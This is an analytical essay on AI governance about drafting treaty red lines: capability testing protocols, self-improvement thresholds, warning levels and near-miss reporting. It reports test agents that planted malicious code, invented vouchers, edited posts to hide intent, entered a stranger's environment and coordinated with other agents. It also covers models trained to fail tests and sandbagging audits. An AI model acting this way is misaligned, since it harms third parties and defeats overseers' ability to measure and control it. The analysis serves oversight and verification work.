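If a model breaks into a well-defended test network and the testers can repeat the result, it has that capability, but if it fails, the testers know only that they did not find the capability with their methods and budget. AISI has a simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an inspectorate with a limit of 10 million would have cleared them all.

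A model can also fail a test for a reason unrelated to the skill being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did not complete another AISI simulation, designed to test attacks on industrial equipment. AISI cautions that this does not necessarily show that the model is bad at such attacks, because it got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network.

As with tests for deception, more attempts only show more about what the model does under the test's conditions. If the test harness prevents the model from using a capability, or the model is holding back, even a million attempts may not reveal it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss proving that testers have brought out enough of a model's capability, and warn that doing so "may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems".

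### Writing the test into a treaty

A model might complete 5 percent of a set of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. If the red line is 20 percent, whether the model crossed it depends on how the treaty says to run the test.

A treaty with a fixed protocol might specify one attempt per task, 2 million tokens and a particular harness. Under that protocol, the model is below the line, and any government that repeats the test should get about the same result. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematical problems, uses a fixed protocol. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and the code is public. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra solved two of the problems, or 3 percent.

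Fixed tests go out of date quickly. The benchmark's problems were all unsolved in August 2026. By the end of October, people had solved 17 of them, with or without AI, according to Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. No model that Epoch had tested by then was trained on data recent enough to include those solutions, but later models could learn them. The newest models complete even the longest of AISI's shorter cyber tasks almost every time, so those tasks can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Publishing a protocol also shows developers exactly what to train for. A company that wants to stay below a red line would train its model to fail the tasks, which is worse than the usual problem of training to pass.

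Under a **best-effort duty**, testers would have to use the best methods reasonably available. They would probably try 50 million tokens and find the model over the line. Gundlach and colleagues similarly recommend measuring a system's maximum capability by running several harnesses and taking the best score. But an adjudicator would find it hard to say when testers had done enough. Before OpenAI published its two settings, a tester who used the official ARC-AGI-3 harness would have seemed careful.

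A treaty could make part of the duty precise by requiring testers to keep adding computation until a tenfold increase improves performance by less than one percentage point, the level at which McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives some reason to expect that gains will eventually shrink, since it found that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. But on AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. The rule would also cover only the amount of computation, and would not account for better prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

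A **safety margin** sets the trigger below the dangerous level to allow for what the testers missed. With a trigger at 4 percent, the example model would be over the line on the 2-million-token test. This is easy to apply, but the same margin would also catch a model that scores 5 percent at any testing budget. In the results above, the gap between ordinary and intensive testing ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 points. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a margin based on last year's models may be too small for this year's.

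**Testing by a rival** gives the evaluator a reason to try hard, because a competing government wants to find the capability. A positive result is also hard to fake if others can repeat it. The main obstacle is access. Scher and Thiergart suggest sending inspectors, or running the test on protected hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough to keep a determined state out. They also mention stealing the model and testing it, though a treaty could hardly require that. Even friendly testers currently depend on the developer. METR's agreement gave OpenAI a legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

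A rival would also learn how to bring out a dangerous skill, and might keep the best method for itself. The rival could train the model to do something it could never do before, so the treaty would need to limit further training.

### A combined clause

The four approaches can compensate for some of one another's faults:

> 1. A system crosses the line if it completes at least 20 percent of the tasks in the Annex, each within ten attempts.
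> 2. The inspectorate uses both the Annex's harness and the developer's, and counts the higher score. It raises the token budget until a tenfold increase adds less than one percentage point to the score.
> 3. Any member state may test the system for 30 days at a secure site, and may spend up to 1 percent of the original training cost on further training. The state's result counts if the inspectorate can repeat it.
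> 4. A task completed by forbidden means counts as a failure, unless those means are themselves a listed capability.
> 5. If the system scores below 20 percent, the developer may offer it for six months, after which the inspectorate tests it again. Such a score is not a finding that the system lacks the capability.

The test need not be expensive. If it had 71 tasks, as AISI's set does, ten $10 attempts at each would cost $7,100 per harness. Ten times that budget would be roughly $71,000, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. The secure site would probably cost far more.

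Under paragraph 5, a negative result expires because better methods may turn up later. This works only if the developer can withdraw the system, which it can't do once the weights are published. A developer that wants to publish weights should therefore have to pass a stricter test, for example one with a lower trigger.

### Experiments that could decide between the options

Researchers could compare the options by hiding known capabilities in models and seeing which kind of test finds them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* did this with ten models and one team of testers, which it acknowledges is too few to estimate detection rates. To show with 95 percent confidence that a method misses fewer than 5 percent of hidden capabilities, a team would have to find the hidden capability in every one of about 60 models. It would also need to test models with no hidden capabilities, to count false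 alarms. If a fixed protocol found nearly as many hidden capabilities as a team free to choose its own methods, the extra work of a best-effort test would be hard to justify.

How much scores rise after release is the useful evidence for setting a safety margin. An inspectorate could measure this by retesting last year's models with this year's harnesses and budgets. If most had gained between 5 and 10 points, a margin of 10 points would be reasonable, but if some had gained nothing and others 40, no single margin would work.

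Testing by a rival has the least evidence behind it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods for detecting secret training runs and data centres, none of which is a capability test. It does recommend exercises in which one team tries to evade the inspectors. To adapt this to capability tests, a company could train a model to fail the published protocol while keeping the skill being tested, then give it to its own testers, a national institute and a team from a rival country. If only the rival team found the skill, governments would have a strong reason to accept the intrusion of rival testing.

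## Drawing a fixed line through continuous growth

Even with the best test, someone has to choose the score at which a ban begins. Suppose a treaty bans systems that complete at least 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks. A system that completes 19.9 percent is practically as dangerous as one that completes 20, so it is hard to justify banning only the second. The same is true of 19.8 and 19.9 percent, and so on down to zero. If capability grows smoothly, any limit is arbitrary because nothing marks the point where the danger begins. A developer whose system scores 20.1 percent can reasonably ask for a slightly higher limit, and the next developer can make the same argument about the new one.

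The objection is especially strong for AI-driven self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. According to The Future Society, participants at the Athens Roundtable in December 2025 noted that this process is continuous and had already begun, so any limit would be politically and technically contentious. Self-improvement has no event comparable to the first working copy that inspectors can look for in self-replication. Engineers accept some code from a model, later let it run experiments, and eventually only check the results.

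### Measuring self-improvement at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross this threshold.

The company also measures how much of its research AI does. It rates tasks on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

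If Claude instantly did the 26 percent of the work it leads, and people did the rest at the old speed, one task after another, the whole job would go about 1.35 times as fast, well short of double. In practice Claude also speeds up much of the remaining work, so the share it leads is a poor guide to the overall pace.

For a more direct estimate, METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR very tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If AI caused 80 percent of the estimated increase, it alone would have raised the pace to about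 1.7 times the old one. At that share, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one before AI alone had doubled it.

Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered informal polls with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. A red line could still be based on the speed of research labour, the measure preferred in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, but labour can speed up much more than progress does if experiments have to wait for computing power.

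| Measure | Reading in 2026 | Possible line | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that Claude leads | 26% | One quarter | Yes |
| Share of research that Claude leads | 26% | One half | No |
| Overall pace of progress | 1.9 times the old pace | Doubling | Too close to call |
| Pace attributable to AI | About 1.7 times | Doubling | Probably not |
| Staff's own estimates of productivity | 12 times | Doubling | Yes |
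| Research with no human in the loop | None | Any at all | No |

Whether growth has doubled also depends on the baseline. A company that gains 30 points a year on some index has doubled its pace if it used to gain 15, but not if it used to gain 20. METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a doubling easier to reach.

Assessments of where Anthropic stood have differed accordingly. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met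 the doubling threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day it announced in a stock-market filing that the company had met that threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the filing relied on the overall rate of progress and on what Anthropic expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. There was no particular event on 10 November that an inspector could have looked for.

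### An arbitrary point in a defensible range

The argument from small steps is too broad, because it would also rule out speed limits and voting ages. A town that sets a limit of 30 km/h outside a school can show that 5 would be needlessly slow and that 80 would kill children, even though it cannot show that 31 is dangerous. It picks a round number in between because drivers need to know what the limit is.

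For self-improvement, the time that overseers need could justify a range of limits. Suppose an outside review of a new model takes six months. During the review, the developer makes six months' worth of progress at the old pace, a year's worth at double the pace, and five years' worth at ten times the pace. A 10 percent increase in pace hardly matters, while a tenfold increase makes the review nearly useless because the model it describes is long out of date. A sensible limit lies somewhere between, but this argument supports 1.5 or 3 times the old pace about as well as it supports double.

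The comparison with traffic is weaker when it comes to evidence. Traffic engineers have records of millions of crashes, but CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Measurements of AI are also much less precise. If a speed camera had the same relative uncertainty as METR's estimate, a reading of 50 km/h would mean only that the car's speed was probably between 39 and 74 km/h.

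### Zero and other conspicuous points

Another reply is that a line can hold because everyone notices it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. The station had no special merit as a meeting place, but each person expected the other to think of it. Such a choice is called a focal point.

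Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. "No gas" is easier to keep to than "some gas", because "some" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Both sides can likewise recognise "no nuclear weapons" as a limit without negotiating, even though a small nuclear weapon may do less damage than a large conventional raid. Once they abandon that limit, no other is as obvious.

It is too late to draw the line for self-improvement at the obvious zero, no AI in AI research, because by August AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research work. A doubling is a round number, but rivals can't see when it happens, so it makes a poor focal point.

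Two other outright bans are still possible. One would cover AI research with no human in the loop, which Anthropic says it has not reached in any area it measures. The other, which the Athens participants discussed, would cover systems that update their own weights autonomously in real time. Whether a model's weights change while it is running is a yes-or-no question that engineers can check. But Schelling's argument helps find a line that rivals can keep to, and that line may not be where the danger is. A company could keep every model's weights fixed, have each model train a successor, and still get much of the growth that the ban was meant to prevent.

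### Numbers and zeros in nuclear arms control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, has long used a conventional number called the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Critics call these figures too high, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

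The IAEA has kept the significant quantity despite this criticism, partly because it uses the number to plan inspections, not to decide what is legal. The inspections are meant to detect a loss of that size in time. A state that secretly diverts even 1 kilogram of plutonium to a weapons programme has still broken its promise.

An AI treaty could copy this arrangement by banning research with no human in the loop and using the measured pace only to decide which companies to inspect. An error in the number would then waste inspectors' time or delay a visit, but it would not put anyone in violation of the ban. The number would need updating more often than the IAEA's, because the pace that overseers can handle depends on their tools and staff, while the physics of plutonium doesn't change.

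The nuclear test ban shows that even a limit of zero needs interpretation. During the negotiations in the 1990s, the nuclear powers wanted different small allowances, ranging from the force of a few pounds of TNT to many tons, but they eventually agreed on none. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, bans any nuclear explosion but does not define the term. The United States interprets this as a ban on any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. That interpretation still allows "subcritical" experiments, in which scientists compress plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting such a reaction.

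In 2020 the US State Department accused Russia of experiments that had crossed the zero-yield limit on nuclear tests, which Russia denied. Monitoring stations abroad may not detect such small underground tests. Setting the limit at zero ended the bargaining over how large a test to allow, but left disputes about what counts as an explosion and whether one took place.

"No human in the loop" would cause similar disputes. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes to its successor each day, and one engineer approves them all in an eight-hour shift, spending about 29 seconds on each. The engineer is technically in the loop, and an inspector who only checked for a signature would find nothing wrong. The treaty would need a test for this phrase like the chain-reaction test. For example, it could require that the work stop without a person's approval and that the person have time to understand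 what they are approving. How much time is enough is again a matter of degree, but inspectors could plant a harmful change and see whether the engineer catches it.

### Letting the cost of mistakes move the line

A drafter can also get a number from the cost of being wrong. A false alarm stops a developer that was still below the dangerous level, and a missed crossing lets one carry on above it. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed crossing, and p the probability, given the measurement, that the developer is above the dangerous level. Stopping it costs (1 − p)F on average, and letting it carry on costs pM. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

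p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a true doubling is the dangerous level and measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is close to what METR's interval implies. If the regulator has no other information, the trigger moves like this:

| Cost of a missed crossing | Stop if the probability exceeds | Measured pace that triggers the ban |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth of a false alarm | 90% | 2.4 times the old pace |
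| The same as a false alarm | 50% | 2.0 times |
| 9 times a false alarm | 10% | 1.6 times |
| 99 times a false alarm | 1% | 1.3 times |

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of about 1.7 times. That would trigger a ban if a missed crossing were nine times as bad as a false alarm, but not if the two were equally bad. Two governments that argue over whether to set the threshold at 1.6 or 2.0 may agree about the measurements and the danger point, and disagree only about how bad each mistake would be.

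How harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed crossing depends on what happens at the line. If a crossing leads to an inspection, a false alarm does little harm and the line should be low, which is one reason to have warning thresholds below a red line. If a crossing leads to a halt in research, a false alarm may delay useful medicines or let a less careful rival take the lead. Frequent false alarms would also lead governments to ignore later alarms.

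People who fear that runaway self-improvement could end in human extinction will set M extremely high. With measurements this rough, a ratio above about 2,300 to 1 pushes the trigger below the old pace, so a company that had not accelerated would be over the line. The formula then amounts to a ban on the whole activity, and its supporters should defend it as one. Better measurement would help both sides. Halving the error raises the trigger in the table's last row from 1.3 to 1.65, which gives developers a reason to let inspectors see more.

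### Where experts agree

Experts broadly agree on what makes a good threshold, but not on how to choose the number. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, collected in September and October 2024 with the OECD and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

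| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Developers should pause if a red line is crossed | 1.27 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
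| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

About a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the largest neutral share for any statement. Respondents showed only moderate support for basing risk thresholds on expert opinion, other industries' limits or cost-benefit analysis, with averages of about 0.6 for each. Opinion was evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically prevent release, mainly because current risk estimates are unreliable.

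The results are suggestive at best. Only 116 of the experts finished the survey, and Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea. The survey also predates most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

Anthropic's doubling threshold falls well short of what these experts wanted, because the company both chose the threshold and decided when it had been met. Outsiders could not fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made checking harder, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. If he is right, a treaty would need inspectors who can see the evidence without publishing it.

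The experts also strongly favoured "future-proof" thresholds (1.47), defined in the survey as thresholds that regulators update frequently. Frequent updates suit a threshold used to decide whom to inspect, but they are a bad fit for a focal point, because moving the line every year gives each government a regular chance to ask for a slightly looser limit.

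## Warning thresholds and the reporting of near misses

A developer can train a model past a red line before anyone has tested it. A warning threshold, set below the red line on the same scale, reduces that risk. A developer whose model reaches it must act, for example by testing more often, tightening security around the weights or pausing training until better safeguards are ready. Participants at the Athens Roundtable wanted certain capability milestones to trigger stricter restrictions automatically, according to The Future Society, but did not define the milestones.

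### How far below the line a warning should sit

Suppose a red line forbids models with a time horizon of 40 hours, meaning that they complete tasks of that length half the time. If capability doubles every four months and the inspectorate tests every three, then between two tests it can grow by a factor of

2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68

In the worst case, a developer's best model scores just under the warning threshold, so nobody acts, and the developer's models keep improving until the next test. For them to stay below the red line until then, the warning threshold must be at most 1/1.68 of the red line, or about 60 percent, which is 24 hours in the example.

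This assumes that the test is accurate. If the true value can be twice the reading, a model that scores 24 hours may already be at 48. The warning then has to be half as high, at about 30 percent of the line, or 12 hours. In general, for a red line L, a time t between tests, a doubling time d and a possible error factor e, the warning level is

W = L / (e × 2^(t/d))

The time t should also include however long it takes to act on a result. If the inspectorate needs a month to analyse a test and issue an order, t is four months, and the two warning levels fall to 50 and 25 percent.

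Testing more often only reduces the growth between tests. Monthly tests with no delay would raise the lower warning level from 30 to 42 percent, but even daily tests could not raise it above 50 percent as long as readings might be wrong by a factor of two.

### Published doubling times

METR and AISI both publish estimates of how fast time horizons grow, METR for software tasks that a model completes half the time and AISI for hacking tasks that it completes 80 percent of the time. The table applies the formula to a three-month testing interval, using figures from METR (2026) and from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

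| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in three months | Warning level | Warning level with a twofold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, as estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 1.30 times | 77% | 39% |
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 1.38 times | 72% | 36% |
| AISI, as estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.56 times | 64% | 32% |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 1.62 times | 62% | 31% |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 2.04 times | 49% | 25% |
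| Hypothetical faster growth | 2 months | 2.83 times | 35% | 18% |

AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's data at the 80 percent level and got 4.2 months, or 4 months if it included Claude Mythos Preview. Four months is therefore a reasonable assumption, but the true doubling time may be shorter. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above AISI's earlier trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

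The estimates also depend on the tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the two estimates did not use exactly the same models. The shorter doubling time alone would lower the warning level from 68 to 62 percent.

An error factor of two is not especially cautious. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an upper bound 2.3 times as high, at 729 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours and the upper bound 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). To allow for an error that large, the warning for a 40-hour line would have to be at about 4 hours, which Opus 4.5 had already passed. Improving the tests would therefore help more here than running them more often. But better tests are hard to build. AISI's longest task takes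 an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate the trend. He writes that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete grew much more slowly than METR's chart would predict. If he is right, a warning based on benchmarks will often come long before a model is dangerous in practice. The formula still works if the doubling time comes from the test that defines the red line. A drafter who takes the line from a benchmark and the doubling time from office work will get the wrong buffer.

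Faster growth would require a lower warning level or more frequent tests. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the inspectorate could keep the warning at 60 percent only by testing every six weeks. It would also have to test models that the public never sees. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, so a quarterly test of released products could have missed all three.

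The formula assumes steady growth, but some capabilities appear suddenly. The first version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, but a later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A warning threshold set at any fraction of the red line would have given no warning, because the first version scored zero. For such capabilities, the warning has to be based on a measure that improves earlier, such as the number of steps of the attack that a model completes.

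### Warning levels in company and Chinese frameworks

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, contained a similar calculation but based it on growth in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase and to design its tests with a sixfold safety buffer. The difference between the two let training continue during the tests.

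Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests with lower alert thresholds. The alert thresholds are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, and it kept the model on sale.

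OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" also needs them during development. High therefore serves as a warning for Critical, but OpenAI did not derive the distance between them from a growth rate. The two levels describe different kinds of ability, so it is hard to say how many doublings separate them.

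Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy, published a framework in July 2025 that sets yellow lines as warnings below its red lines. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer may release it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, between the two lines, the developer should add safeguards and restrict access. In the red zone, above the red line, the developer should suspend release, development or both. When the laboratory tested recent models from several countries, it placed none in the red zone, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. If most models have already crossed a yellow line, it no longer helps an inspector decide which to examine first.

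A warning threshold is meant to be crossed before a model becomes dangerous, so a warning can be correct even if nothing dangerous follows. For example, METR thought Anthropic's July models might have passed the company's early warning threshold but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### One year of breakout time in the Iran deal

In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, negotiators measured the buffer as breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The negotiators wanted at least a year, so that inspectors could detect an attempt and other governments could respond before Iran succeeded.

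The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal turned the goal of keeping Iran from building a bomb into limits that inspectors could check. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and use only about 5,000 centrifuges for enrichment. Exceeding any of these limits breached the deal, even though Iran would still have been months away from a bomb.

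Under an AI treaty, governments could likewise first agree on how much time they need to respond, then calculate the capability level at which a warning would give them that time. If capability doubles every four months, a year's notice requires a warning at one eighth of the red line, or 5 hours for a 40-hour line.

Engineers could calculate the Iranian buffer from how fast a given number of centrifuges enriches uranium. AI has no comparable physical basis for a buffer, because nobody can calculate when a research team will find a better training method. The Iranian buffer also depended on both sides keeping the deal. The United States left in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2024 the American secretary of state put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

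### How aviation and nuclear power learn from near misses

A warning threshold covers only what evaluators measure. A near miss, an event that could have crossed a red line but stopped short, can reveal a danger that evaluators did not test for. At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres called for more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents, Xinhua reported.

American aviation learned the value of near-miss reports in 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

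The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing its findings. The FAA may not use the reports to penalize anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for a violation it discovers in some other way if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found that person in violation in the previous five years.

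This protection exists because the crew are often the only people who know about a near miss. If pilots could lose their licences for reporting one, most would stay silent, and the regulator would be unable to learn about the incident or penalise anyone for it.

Nuclear regulators rate how serious an event was on a common scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident such as Chernobyl. Events with no safety significance are at level 0. An event can reach level 3 without releasing any radiation if it has used up most of the plant's protection. To grade such an event, assessors ask how bad the consequences could have been and how many safety barriers were left.

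In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Nobody was hurt, but the event was rated level 3 on the International Nuclear Event Scale.

### What AI developers must report

The three main sets of reporting duties for AI developers mostly cover harm that has already happened. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it explains how a developer can meet the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents.

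| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | Stolen weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; a catastrophic risk that causes harm; certain deception of the developer | The same categories as California |
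| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Near misses | Generally no, but a serious breach counts even if nobody is injured | Only deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | As in California |

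New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered more near misses than the final law. It included a model acting without a user's request, or weights escaping, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Legislators later replaced that definition with one based on California's but kept the short reporting deadline, so New York will hear about the same events as California, only sooner.

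### Grading the British incident

In August 2026 AISI disclosed a near miss of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes how agents in a hacking test acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. AISI had run a challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters for hacking requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

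The overall rate was 8 percent, but it differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

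In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the change. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, a suspicious outsider ran some of the agent's code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

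A scale for AI events could use the same two questions as the nuclear one:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The action could not have led to serious harm |
| 1 | It could have, but at least two technical barriers still held |
| 2 | One technical barrier still held |
| 3 | Only human alertness or luck prevented the harm |
| 4 | The harm occurred |

The malicious code change gets a 3, because only a person's judgement kept it out of the project. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The code that ran in isolation could get a 2, since a technical barrier contained it, or a 3, since the barrier existed only because a stranger was careful. The offer to collaborate is probably a 1 by itself, but it made the other actions easier to repeat.

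Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so it makes sense to give the whole incident a single grade of 3, based on its worst part. Adding up 19 separate grades would make the incident look worse than a single action that came closer to disaster.

The missing filters should not lower the grade, because filters that testers have switched off protect nobody. Their absence does make the grade weaker evidence about the public products, which have those filters. The test also gave some agents a faulty description that made the challenge look impossible within the rules, although others misbehaved with correct instructions. It is unclear when the agents understood that their targets were real. That matters for predicting how often similar behavior might occur elsewhere, but the maintainer was in the same danger whatever the agent believed.

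Whether this was a near miss depends on the red line. It was one if the line is based on harm. But if the line forbids an AI system to enter other people's computers without permission, the agent may have crossed it by accessing the outsider's isolated environment. The outsider chose to run the code, but presumably did not mean to let an agent in.

None of the three reporting duties clearly covers an incident like this. Nobody was injured, the agent deceived strangers rather than its developer, and the most serious attack failed. The duties also apply to developers, while AISI is a government body that was testing companies' models. New York's original definition would have fit better, because the agent acted in ways no user had requested and showed it was capable of a serious attack.

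### Two objections

Critics worry that a warning threshold will become the accepted level. Once several models have crossed it without a disaster, officials may stop paying attention, and developers may treat everything below the red line as permitted. For example, AISI writes in its account that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

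A low warning level makes officials more likely to conclude that a warning was false, because they may see nothing go wrong for months afterward. If the warning level is 30 percent of the red line and the measured quantity doubles every four months, an accurate reading triggers the warning about seven months before the line is reached.

The best approach is to attach consequences to the warning threshold that increase as results are confirmed. A first reading above the threshold could require only a second, more thorough test within a month, so a false alarm would cause little disruption. If the second test confirms the result, further training would stop until the developer shows that its safeguards are adequate. The developer would then have to justify continuing, whereas with a warning alone an official has to justify stopping the training. A wrong second reading would still halt training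 needlessly, so this works only if the tests are reasonably reliable.

The objection to near-miss reporting is that a report can become evidence against whoever files it. If a company describes how its agents broke into a server, prosecutors could use that description, so the company's lawyers may advise staff to investigate less and write down as little as possible. In its report, AISI is unusually frank about its own mistakes, but it is a public body with no product to sell, so its frankness is weak evidence of what a company would do.

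Aviation's way of protecting those who report near misses would only partly work for AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so removing a company's name from a report would rarely hide its identity. A reporting system for AI would have to rely on limits to how authorities may use a report. For example, a prosecutor could be barred from using the report itself but allowed to use server logs or other evidence obtained independently.

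Such protection could let a reckless company escape punishment by reporting its violations each week. The aviation rules suggest two limits. Protection would not cover deliberate violations or events that caused serious harm, and it would lapse if the company reported late. OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after noting it internally, so it would have lost protection under a ten-day limit like aviation's. A short deadline may lead to mistaken reports, which companies should be able to correct without losing protection.

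## How definitions are gamed and how drafters reply

A ban can fail even if everyone seems to obey it. A company can work out exactly what the text covers and arrange its business so that the ban no longer applies, although the danger remains. This has happened often in other industries, and drafters have had decades to respond.

### Meeting the limit and passing the test

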